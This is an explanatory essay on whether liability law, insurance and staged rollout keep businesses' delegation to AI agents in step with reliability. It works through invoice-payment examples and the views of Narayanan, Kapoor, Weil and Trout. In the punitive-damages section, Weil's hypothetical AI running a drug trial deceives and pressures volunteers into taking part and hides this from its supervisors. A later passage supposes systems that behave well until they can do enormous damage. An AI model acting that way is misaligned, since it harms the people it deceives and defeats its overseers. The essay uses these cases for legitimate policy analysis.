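# Whether liability, insurance and staged rollout keep AI delegation in step with reliability

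## The argument and the terms it uses

AI delegation means letting an AI system make decisions or take actions without a person checking each one. For example, a shop delegates refunds if its software sends the money itself, but not if the software only drafts refunds for a clerk to approve. Companies and public agencies face this choice more often as they adopt AI agents, programs that take an instruction in ordinary language, plan the steps and carry them out. Critics worry that these organisations will delegate decisions before the systems' record justifies it.

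An optimistic answer comes from economics. Whoever pays for a system's errors will give it only the work it has proved able to do, so decisions pass to AI no faster than its reliability allows. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, hold a version of this view. It relies on liability law, which makes people pay for harm they cause, on insurance, which puts a price on that prospect, and on staged rollout, in which a firm widens a system's use step by step and checks the results before each step. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

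1. The party that delegates bears the cost of the system's errors.
2. That party can tell how reliable the system is.
3. That party acts on what it knows, and holds back where the expected loss exceeds the benefit.
4. Therefore delegation follows reliability.

The argument concerns honest mistakes by AI systems in legitimate use, and leaves fraud and sabotage aside.

Reliability here means how rarely and how predictably a system fails across the conditions in which people use it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into consistency (repeating a task gives the same result), robustness (performance holds up when, for example, an invoice arrives in a new layout), predictability (the system's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (there is a limit to how bad the failures get). They keep safety out of their overall score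 because a system that behaves well 99 times and does enormous damage on the hundredth could still have a high average. Capability is different from all four, since a system can do very difficult work and still be unreliable.

A numerical example shows what premise 3 requires of a firm. Suppose that letting an agent pay a supplier's invoice is worth $20 to the firm, after the cost of the software and ordinary checks, and that a rare failure costs $50 million. The loss could be that large because an agent with authority over a whole payment run can empty an account or leave a critical supplier unpaid. The firm breaks even if the agent fails once in 2.5 million invoices ($50 million divided by $20), because the expected loss per invoice then equals the benefit. It should therefore delegate if the agent fails once in five million invoices, an expected loss of $10 per invoice, but keep using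 clerks if the agent fails once in a million, an expected loss of $50.

Any one of the premises can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 is false where the loss falls on somebody else (an externalised harm), where the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay, or where nobody can establish which of several companies caused the loss. Premise 2 depends on how much people can learn from a short clean record about a failure that occurs once in a million uses, and on which faults a staged rollout exposes. Premise 3 depends on whether people who do pay for errors hold back. Insurance affects all three because an insurer takes over part of the cost, may know more about the risk than its client does, and can make the client more or less careful. Whether insurers can price AI risk is therefore a large, separate question.

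Older work on accidents identified some of these weak points. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, listed four factors that determine whether liability or advance regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay in full, whether it will face a suit, and what the system costs to run. Premise 2 concerns knowledge of the risk, and premise 1 fails if the injurer cannot pay or never faces a suit. Shavell's list does not cover premise 3, but Trout (2025) does in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout points out that the proofs that liability produces the right amount of care assume rational and fully informed actors, no insurance, and courts that work as intended. Overconfidence breaks the assumption of rationality, and pressure from competitors can distort even a rational firm's choices.

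### One invoice and the parties around it

*RAILS (2026)*, a proposal for settling transactions between AI agents, describes a purchasing agent that reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part meets it, and releases the payment, with no person involved. Suppose the buyer is a manufacturer.

A model developer trained the language model that the agent runs on. A product maker turned that model into a purchasing tool, wrote its standing instructions and connected it to the bank. Both count as developers. The manufacturer is the deployer because it puts the tool to work and decides which invoices the tool may pay on its own. One of its employees sets the spending cap and handles what the tool flags. The supplier is waiting to be paid, and the manufacturer's customer is waiting for the machine that needs the part. A bystander has no contract with any of them but may be standing next to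 the machine when an unsuitable part breaks. An insurer may have sold policies to several of these companies without knowing that they all depend on the same model.

Delegation happens at an identifiable moment, when the employee turns off the requirement to preview and approve each payment and the agent starts making the decision. *Acting with AI (2026)*, a framework for the law of civil wrongs, treats turning off approvals as the user's own decision to relax control, provided the user had a meaningful chance to review and knew what the setting did.

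Most of the errors an agent can make are mundane. *Bank-World (2026)*, a test of agents on simulated banking work, gives examples such as charging a customer twice for the same fees and making a payment before anyone had approved it. A subtler error does not show up in the payment records. The agent orders the wrong part, which leaves the manufacturer worse off even though the agent had valid authority, paid an honest supplier, and received exactly what it ordered.

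Contract law is fairly plain about whether the manufacturer or the supplier bears the mistake. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national statutes that the UN General Assembly took up in a resolution of December 2024, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A surprising outcome does not by itself release the deployer. States may add an optional article covering actions that the deployer could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the deployer did not expect them. Under that article, a supplier that received an agent's order for 4,000 parts from a customer that always buys four could probably not insist on the sale. The injured bystander has no contract to rely on and needs a liability claim.

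### How a liability claim works

The bystander must show that they suffered harm and that the defendant's conduct or product caused it. Under negligence, the defendant then pays only for harm caused by a lack of due care, the level of precaution that a court requires. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took due care. The payment, called damages, should equal the loss. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as applying mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

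Product liability is a partial exception. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a consumer must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* notes that the directive expressly counts software and AI-integrated products as products. The new rules apply from 9 December 2026, according to another law firm's summary, Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025).

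The choice between negligence and strict liability matters to the optimistic argument. If a firm spends x on care each time it does something risky, and an accident then has probability p(x) and causes harm h, the best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm under strict liability pays both terms, so it picks that level. A firm under negligence also picks it if the courts have set the standard correctly, because falling short would expose it to paying h. Shavell therefore finds that the two rules lead to the same level of care.

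The two rules differ in how much of the activity the firm undertakes. Under negligence, a careful firm pays x each time but never p(x)h, so it does too much. Here, the amount of activity is the number of invoices the firm hands to an agent. Suppose the agent fails once in a million invoices and the $50 million loss falls on outsiders. Under strict liability, each delegated invoice carries an expected bill of $50 against a gain of $20, so the firm stops delegating. Under negligence, a firm that has installed every reasonable safeguard owes nothing for the failure, so it gains $20 on each invoice and has reason to delegate all of them. A court could in principle ask whether the firm should have delegated so much, but courts mostly judge how carefully a party acted because they seldom have the information to judge how often it should have acted.

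### How insurance works

An insured firm pays a regular premium to protect itself against a large loss. The policy has a deductible, the part of each loss that the firm pays before cover begins, and a limit, the most that the insurer will pay. Exclusions are the kinds of loss that the policy does not cover. If the manufacturer has a $10 million limit and suffers the $50 million failure, it pays about $40 million itself. If the policy excludes AI errors, the manufacturer pays the full $50 million.

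Insurers can offer this because they pool risks. If 10,000 firms each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million in a given year, no firm can predict whether it will have a loss, but the insurer can expect about ten claims, and in most years between four and sixteen. A premium of $1,000 per firm covers the average, before expenses and a margin for bad years. This calculation depends on the losses being independent. If all 10,000 firms run the same model, one fault may produce thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers call this danger accumulation risk. To cover very large or simultaneous losses, insurers buy their own insurance from other insurers, which is called reinsurance.

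In principle, the firm's incentives can still hold. If the insurer can observe how careful a client is and sets the premium at p(x)h, a firm that delegates recklessly pays a higher premium every year instead of paying once, after a disaster. Two problems make this difficult.

Moral hazard is the loss of caution that follows when someone else will pay. A driver with a full damage waiver on a rental car will squeeze into parking spaces they would avoid in their own car. Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest clients tend to buy the most insurance because the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. If a phone shop sells screen cover to everyone at one price, people who drop their phones sign up and careful owners decline, so the price rises and even more careful owners stay out. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable (2026)* applies both ideas to AI agents. Insured users may move their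 agents into higher-stakes work, while high-risk users buy high coverage limits and low-risk users drop out of a pool that charges everyone the same.

Insurers have tools against both. Deductibles make the client bear part of any loss, and individual pricing keeps careful clients in the pool. An insurer can also inspect a client's safeguards and refuse cover to anyone who lacks them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want insurers to test the AI systems as well. Their lead author works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the proposal.

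### How a staged rollout works

Software engineers have long released new versions to a small share of users first. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how they send a little of the traffic to the new version (the canary), leave the rest on the old one (the control), compare the two, and then proceed, pause or roll back. If the new version fails on 20% of the requests it receives, releasing it to 5% of traffic means the defect spoils 1% of all requests instead of 20%, and the engineers still learn of it. The trial has to be large enough and long enough to resemble normal use, because a handful of requests gives no useful signal about a service that handles many kinds.

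A firm can widen an AI agent's tasks and permissions in stages, as well as its number of users. The manufacturer might let its agent pay 5% of the invoices below $500 while clerks handle the rest, compare the rates of double payment, and only then raise the share or the cap. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) offers some criteria for choosing which tasks to delegate first: how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could undo it, and how much effort it would take to check the result. By those criteria, drafting a payment comes well before sending one. The paper's broader aim is to match trust in a system to its true capability, which is close to what premises 2 and 3 require together.

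### What "delegation follows reliability" can mean

People who defend the conclusion sometimes mean different things by it. The strongest version is that delegation never outruns reliability, meaning that no firm hands over work on which the system's failure rate is above break-even. A single manufacturer whose agent fails once in a million invoices would refute this version if that rate were above break-even.

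A more modest claim is that when firms delegate more than an agent's reliability justifies, they soon pull back, having lost little money. One bad decision does not refute this claim, which depends on how long the excess delegation lasts and how much it costs in total. Both are hard to judge when failures are rare. A firm that pays 100,000 invoices a year with the one-in-a-million agent would wait ten years, on average, for its first $50 million failure. Until then, its accounts would show a gain of $2 million a year.

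The weakest claim is that delegation may outrun reliability, even for a long time and at considerable expense, without causing a catastrophe. Trout sets the threshold for a catastrophic loss at $100 million. By that measure, one $50 million failure is not a catastrophe, but the same failure at three firms at once would be.

Even if the strongest claim is true, it does not rule out catastrophe. Suppose that every firm delegates only above break-even, using agents that fail once in five million invoices, and that together the firms delegate fifteen million invoices. They gain $300 million and should expect three failures, which cost $150 million. Each firm delegated sensibly, but if all three failures come from one fault in a shared model, the result is a catastrophe by Trout's measure.

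## The case that those who pay for errors delegate only what has proved reliable

*AI as Normal Technology* is the fullest statement of the optimistic argument. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, published it through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, in that it may transform the economy, but people and organisations will adopt it at their own pace and stay in control of it. The paper deals with liability only briefly because it argues mainly against people who expect superintelligent AI. Its argument about delegation is based on how organisations behave when mistakes are expensive.

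Proponents of this view claim that organisations are slow to adopt AI for tasks with serious consequences, and will remain slow. The more complex a model is, the harder it is for developers to foresee every condition in which it will be used. They can miss even obvious faults. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because nobody had expected users to continue for more than a few turns.

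Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". Firms will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, since every human check slows the work. But a firm that removes the checks can no longer see what the system is doing, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of error will stop most firms from going too far. Their proposed controls include audits, limits on what a system can access, and automatic stops when something looks wrong. They predict that supervising AI will take up a growing share of people's jobs, mainly because of market forces.

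Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a system has to do well in less critical work before anyone trusts it with more critical work. They call this kind of progression "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might take the instruction literally and break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned before anyone let it make important decisions.

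Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a person should approve every AI decision, because that would give up most of the benefit of automation. The reviewer would end up approving decisions without scrutiny, or the firm would lose out to a competitor with a less safe system. This creates some tension in the account, because market forces penalize excessive checking as well as excessive error. How much checking firms keep depends on what each costs them.

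### The break-even failure rate

Let B be the benefit to a firm of delegating one task, p the probability that the system fails at it, and L the loss if it does. The firm gains B each time and loses L with probability p, so its expected gain is B − pL. Delegation is worthwhile only if this is positive, which requires

p < B/L

The ratio B/L is the break-even failure rate. For the supplier's invoice, it is the one failure in 2.5 million worked out earlier.

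The formula shows why a firm would start with less critical work. If the manufacturer caps its agent's payments so that the worst failure costs $2,000, the break-even rate rises to one in 100. An agent that fails once in 1,000 invoices is then worth using, since it causes an average loss of $2 per invoice and brings in $20. If the worst failure costs $200,000, the same agent causes an average loss of $200 per invoice, so the firm should keep it away from those payments in its own interest, without a regulator having to require it.

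It also shows how much checking is worth paying for. Suppose the agent fails once in two million invoices and each failure costs $50 million. The expected loss is $25 per invoice, which is $5 more than the firm saves by delegating. A second automatic check costs $4 per invoice and halves the failure rate, so the expected loss falls to $12.50 and the firm gains $3.50 per invoice. If the check cost $10, the firm would do better to keep its clerks.

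The example so far assumes that the clerks never make a $50 million mistake. If they make such mistakes at a rate q, only the agent's additional failures count against it, and the condition becomes p < q + B/L. An agent that fails less often than the clerks is then worth using even if it saves no money. This matters in work such as driving, where people cause many accidents.

To use the formula, a firm needs an estimate of p, which would have been hard to get in early 2026. Gilbane Advisor (2026), a technology newsletter, quoted a post in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the industry lacked good tools for measuring reliability, "or even a good definition of reliability". They tried to supply a definition by dividing reliability into four parts. The admission is awkward for two of the three, who expect firms to adopt AI according to its reliability, although a firm with no good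 estimate could also respond by waiting.

### Why full liability brings private and public interests together

A firm that follows the formula does what is best for itself. Whether this is also best for everyone else depends on who bears the loss. For society, L includes every loss, whoever suffers it, but the firm counts only the part it expects to pay, D. The firm's threshold is therefore B/D, while society's is B/L, and the two are equal when D equals L.

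If the firm expects to pay only half of a $50 million loss, it will accept up to one failure in 1.25 million invoices, so it will use the agent that fails once in two million. The firm gains an average of $7.50 per invoice after paying its share of the losses, but society loses $5 per invoice once the other half is included.

Shavell's model of accidents gives the same result for care. Under strict liability, the firm will buy the $4 check because it saves the firm more than $4, and it will delegate only if the benefit exceeds the combined cost of the check and the remaining risk. Both decisions are best for society. A negligence rule generally does not produce both, because a firm that has taken due care pays nothing for the remaining accidents and so has no reason to limit how much it delegates.

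This result is attractive because it requires little of the government. To set the right limit on delegation, a regulator would have to know B, p and the price of every check, for every firm and every task. A court under strict liability only has to establish what caused the harm and how large it was. The firm, which usually knows more about its own business, does the rest of the calculation. But the result assumes that victims sue and win, that the firm can pay, and that it acts on a sound estimate of the risk.

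Reputation and customer choice give firms further reasons for caution. A customer whom an agent has charged twice for a $30 order is unlikely to sue, but may well shop elsewhere. Business customers can ask for evidence of reliability before they sign a contract, so they can influence a firm before anything goes wrong. When damages are less than the harm, the fear of losing customers can make up some of the difference. But if damages already cover the whole loss, the same fear can make a firm too cautious. It may refuse to delegate work that the agent does well enough, because the firm loses a sale when a customer moves to a competitor, while society loses very little.

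None of this works if customers cannot tell a safe firm from an unsafe one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unregulated markets often fail because consumers find it hard to judge whether products are safe and workers find it hard to judge whether workplaces are safe.

### The evidence of slow adoption

Most of their evidence concerns the pace of adoption. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of predictive optimisation, which means making decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of what they will do. Courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and child protection agencies to estimate the risk of maltreatment. Most of these applications relied on decades-old statistical methods, typically a regression on a few hand-picked variables. More complex methods were rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no use of transformers,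 the type of model behind current chatbots. They conclude that adoption in these areas lags decades behind invention, and that safety is a major reason.

The list is good evidence that institutions were slow to adopt complex models, but weaker evidence that they were slow because they bore the consequences of their mistakes. If a court wrongly scores a defendant as dangerous, the defendant goes to jail and the court loses nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that regulation often enforces the limits, as with the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. An old method also isn't necessarily reliable, yet these applications had spread widely.

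Their example of what can go wrong is a tool that Epic, a hospital software supplier, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. The example gives hospitals a reason to be cautious about complex models, but it doesn't show that they were cautious, since they were already using the tool when its weaknesses came to light. The tool only alerted doctors, who still decided on treatment, so this was not delegation in the strict sense.

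Self-driving cars fit the argument better. Driving software improves with practice, but this has taken more than two decades because companies could not safely expand each trial far beyond the last. By comparison, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player after only hours of practice. Crashes are visible and expensive, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety has helped decide which companies succeeded, with Waymo ahead of the more aggressive Cruise and Tesla.

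They think a similar gap between capability and reliability has held back AI agents, even in travel booking and customer service, where mistakes are far less serious than on the road. At a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic in March, a reporter for Fortune (2026) saw its agent Claude Cowork struggle at first with a fairly simple sorting task in a spreadsheet, then build a sophisticated budget forecast with no apparent trouble. A manager who had seen only the forecast would have thought it safe to delegate the sorting.

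For work that isn't safety-critical, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on figures from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. A critic objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that a survey of adults leaves out companies that build AI into their own software and probably misses the heaviest users. The critic expects AI to spread within years, as smartphones and internet search did. The critic also has little doubt that major businesses already discuss decisions with AI and possibly defer to it, but gives no figures for that last suggestion.

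The same critic's more damaging point is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and very little about the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor give two explanations for the delay: firms and regulators worry about errors, and people and organisations need time to change their habits and procedures. Only the worry about errors ties delegation to reliability. If a firm is slow because it has to retrain its staff, it will speed up when the training is finished, whether or not the system has become more reliable. The adoption figures cannot separate these explanations.

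### The limits that the authors set

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to give firms an adequate incentive for safety in many cases, and want regulation to fill the gaps. They point out that competition has often reduced safety, as it did among American steamboat operators, mining companies and meatpackers. These companies could leave others to bear the cost of their accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor say this kind of competition ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost themselves. They count liability as one such form of regulation, alongside inspections and safety labels, but note that it works less well when causes are uncertain and may discourage useful technology.

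A blunter version of the argument has since entered American politics. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warned that US law might not cover agents that go rogue. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) supports making AI companies liable but objects to treating liability as a reason not to regulate. He agrees with the entrepreneur Mark Cuban that somebody still has to pass new laws for AI or work out how existing ones apply. On this question, Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Marcus than to the White House.

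They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They also acknowledge that commercial races may be an exception if AI brings a large enough competitive advantage. For example, a manufacturer that expects to lose its customers unless it automates may value each delegated invoice at $200 instead of $20, which under the formula raises its break-even failure rate to one in 250,000. Much of the extra $180 is business taken from competitors rather than a gain to society, so even a firm that pays for all the harm it causes may delegate too much.

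Very large deployers are another possible exception. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed the data on them, the company's subsequent bankruptcy would do little to make up for the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident itself. They propose keeping power dispersed and making society better able to absorb shocks, which they call resilience.

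Public agencies belong on this list too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, evidently after too little testing. They treat it as a warning that governments lose trust when they adopt AI too quickly. But a city does not lose customers to a rival when its chatbot gives bad advice, so it largely lacks one of the pressures that are supposed to restrain firms.

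### What they have revised

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They added that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not remove the obstacles to adoption, and the safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. Slow adoption therefore does not prove that the systems firms do adopt are under control.

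A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) withdrew part of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their systems. They also wrote that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity.

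The admission about precautions bears on premise 3, that the party that pays will hold back. It concerns AI developers and their own agents, so it does not prove that a manufacturer would be careless with its supplier payments. But developers understand these systems better than almost anyone, and if they skip basic precautions, superior knowledge is not enough to make a party careful. They may have been careless because they did not expect to pay for the consequences, in which case the problem is with premise 1. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals fit both readings. They now say that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this clear, which would strengthen the incentive to be careful. They also want standards for how these companies govern themselves, which would be less necessary if that incentive were enough.

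Narayanan and Kapoor have kept most of the framework. In a July conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called it correct unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. In a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Kapoor explained that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker need not wait for an organisation to change its procedures. This does not affect the argument about honest mistakes.

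In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) again predicted, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that human and organisational change would set the pace. They also complained that people resist self-driving cars even though these are safer than human drivers. If they are right about the cars, delegation can lag behind reliability as well as outrun it. Under the formula, every trip that a person drives unnecessarily is then a loss caused by caution, which the optimistic argument tends to leave out.

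### Why social media turned out differently

Social media is the hardest case for the argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor raise it themselves. Companies let AI algorithms control what billions of people see in their feeds, and critics have blamed those algorithms for many social ills. Competition made matters worse when TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations. Market forces arguably failed to align the companies' revenue with the public good, and regulators were slow to step in.

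According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the main difference is how easily harm can be traced to its cause. After a car crash, investigators can usually establish whether the vehicle was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. When a teenager who spends hours a day on social media becomes depressed, it is extremely hard to tell whether the feed was the cause, and researchers still disagree about the effects on the whole population. A company that nobody can connect to the harm does not pay damages or lose customers over it.

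This answer is reasonable, but it makes the optimistic argument conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some future uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media. A payment agent that sends $50 million to the wrong account resembles transport, because the money is missing and the bank has a record. An agent that screens job applicants and rejects slightly too many good ones is closer to social media, because no single rejection looks like an error and the applicants never learn what happened. For such uses, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments gather evidence early and require companies to be open about their systems.

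Attribution may not be the whole explanation, however. A feed that kept people scrolling reliably did what the company wanted. The company had tested it extensively and had good reason to extend its use. It delegated a task that the system had proved reliable at, but the task's side effects fell on other people. Measuring the system's performance better would not have changed the company's decision unless someone had also made it pay for those effects.

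Another difference Narayanan and Kapoor mention is that society has had more than a century to develop standards for safe transport. In the early decades of the car, few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety.

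## Two replies: redesign liability and insurance, or set safety rules in advance

The optimistic argument holds only if whoever delegates to an AI system bears the cost of its errors. Two groups of critics doubt that present law ensures this. One wants to change liability and insurance to ensure it. The other thinks compensation for the worst harms would come too late, if at all, so governments should set rules in advance. Both write mainly about frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. Their proposals apply little, if at all, to a manufacturer that uses an AI agent for payments.

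### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, wants to make liability the main instrument of AI policy. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that frontier AI creates risks its developers do not bear, and that the textbook response is to make them pay. Economists usually recommend a tax for carbon dioxide, because every ton does the same damage and nobody can trace a flood to one emitter. Weil thinks AI differs on both points. Harm can be traced to a particular system, so the people it hurts have someone to sue, and two models of the same size can carry very different risks, so there is no obvious unit to tax.

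Weil has kept to the three parts of his proposal: strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. In February, Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would present all three.

Weil puts strict liability first because he expects negligence claims to fail. The injured person would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to make these systems safe. Courts would also be unlikely to ask whether the developer should have deployed the system at all. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he adds that US product liability would help little, since a claim about a bad design usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative existed.

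In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should treat developing powerful, poorly understood AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, subject to strict liability like blasting or keeping a tiger.

This would not automatically reach the manufacturer in the invoice example. Weil told AXRP that a victim might be able to sue every company in the chain, but that a court would assess each company's step separately and apply negligence to any that was not abnormally dangerous. Letting a purchasing agent pay invoices below $500 probably isn't abnormally dangerous. The model developer might then pay for a failure even if it was careful, while the manufacturer, which decided how much to delegate, would pay only if it was careless. The developer could pass the cost on in its prices, but this would restrain the manufacturer only if the price rose with the risk of each use.

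The insurance requirement deals with developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause and with developers that do not believe in the risk. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and require that much cover. To deploy the system, a developer would have to find an affordable policy or investors willing to put up the same amount of capital. Weil prefers this to a licence that a government grants or refuses, because a developer will pay the premium only if the system is worth more than its expected harm. The requirement also gives a say to insurers, whose business depends on caution.

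Insurance can cover only so much harm, however. Weil understands that the largest policies now cover around $10 billion. He would assume a low limit at first and raise it if developers managed to buy more coverage. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes that would exceed any such limit and for which compensation would not be feasible. A company that would go bankrupt either way has no financial reason to care whether it causes ten times as much harm as it can pay for, or a thousand times.

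### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil would have courts impose punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, after a near miss. A near miss here means a harm that was small enough to pay for but could easily have been far worse.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is split among the hundred participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

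In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that is too large to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. EP measures how much the precautions that would have prevented this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all compensable harm. If the same deception harmed every participant, EP/EA is one and S is $20 million. A participant who fell ill because of a mistyped dose might receive nothing extra, since better checks on typing would have done little to reduce a tendency to deceive.

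Because CT is an expected amount, the formula also accounts for failures that might never have come to light. The award above is calculated as if the near miss was certain. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in this visible way, a $2 billion award would mean an expected payment of only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. But CT would also fall to $1 million, so the formula would raise the total award to $20 billion and bring the expected payment back to $2 billion. A $20 billion award is twice the largest policy that Weil thinks insurers now sell.

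The method therefore depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion. With only ten near misses, the limit is $100 billion, a tenth of the harm from the catastrophe in the example.

### Objections to the punitive element

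American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. They are also wary of punitive awards many times larger than the compensation, because of the constitutional guarantee of due process, and in Weil's example the ratio is 200 to one. Weil replies that punitive damages exist to deter conduct that compensation alone would deter too little, and that such conduct need not be reckless. He believes state courts could change the rule but doubts they will, since they have long ignored a similar argument from two scholars more prestigious than he is. He has more hope for legislation, which might answer the constitutional objection because it would warn companies in advance.

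A second objection is that juries cannot estimate tiny probabilities. If the jury in the drug case had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, each participant would have received $2 million instead of $20 million. Weil answers that every policy on such risks relies on estimating them, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. Experts could test whether the model was capable of causing a given kind of catastrophe and, if so, how likely that was. The jury would then ask what the developer should have concluded when it deployed the system.

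Weil also argues that jury errors matter little as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. This is true only if developers can pay the largest awards. If the correct award is $8 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $1 billion or $15 billion, the average is right, but a developer that can pay at most $10 billion expects to pay only $5.5 billion. Unbiased errors therefore weaken the incentive when awards could exceed what a developer can pay, which is where Weil most needs it to work.

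Weil concedes much of a third objection, that some catastrophes may come without warning. If a system behaves well until it can do enormous damage, nobody has an earlier case to bring. Developers might also remove the small, visible failures without reducing the large risk. The EP/EA term should discourage this, provided courts can estimate it. Weil points out that the expectation of a lawsuit is enough to deter developers, even if no near miss happens. But if developers have good reason to think near misses unlikely, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, which brings him close to the people who want rules first.

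Weil (2024) lists other gaps in *The limits of liability*. Liability does not pay for safety research that every competitor can use, and developers may move to countries with weaker laws. Liability also does little to restrain officials, who respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. A city that delegates decisions to a chatbot would therefore remain largely outside his scheme.

Some critics fear that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. Where AI benefits people who do not pay for it, he would rather subsidise the benefit than excuse developers from liability for harm.

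### Trout's test for insurance

Weil relies on insurers to be the cautious party, and Trout examines when they would be. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in selling AI insurance, although the company did not fund the article.

The framework starts from the ideal conditions under which liability alone produces the right amount of care. Under those conditions, insurance cannot improve a firm's choices and may make the firm careless. Insurance reduces harm only when something already distorts the firm's decisions and the insurer's correction outweighs the moral hazard that insurance adds.

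In the invoice example, suppose a company has assets of $10 million and its agent fails once in a million invoices, causing $50 million of harm to outsiders. The company can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is $10 per invoice, and it delegates because it gains $20 per invoice. If the law requires $50 million of cover, and an insurer that knows the failure rate charges $50 per invoice, the company goes back to its clerks because the premium exceeds the gain.

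Now suppose the company has $30 million and the insurer bases its premium only on revenue. Without insurance, the company expected to lose $30 on each invoice it delegated, so it kept its clerks. With insurance, delegating another invoice costs it nothing, so it delegates them all. The insurance requirement therefore causes harm in this company, although it prevented harm in the other.

Trout expects insurers to be most useful where losses are rare, very large and fall on outsiders. Bystanders, unlike customers, cannot punish a careless firm by taking their business elsewhere. Overconfident founders learn about risk from frequent losses, but not from a disaster that has never happened. The race for market share and the hope of a government rescue make the problem worse. Trout thinks insurers have little to add for ordinary failures that harm customers.

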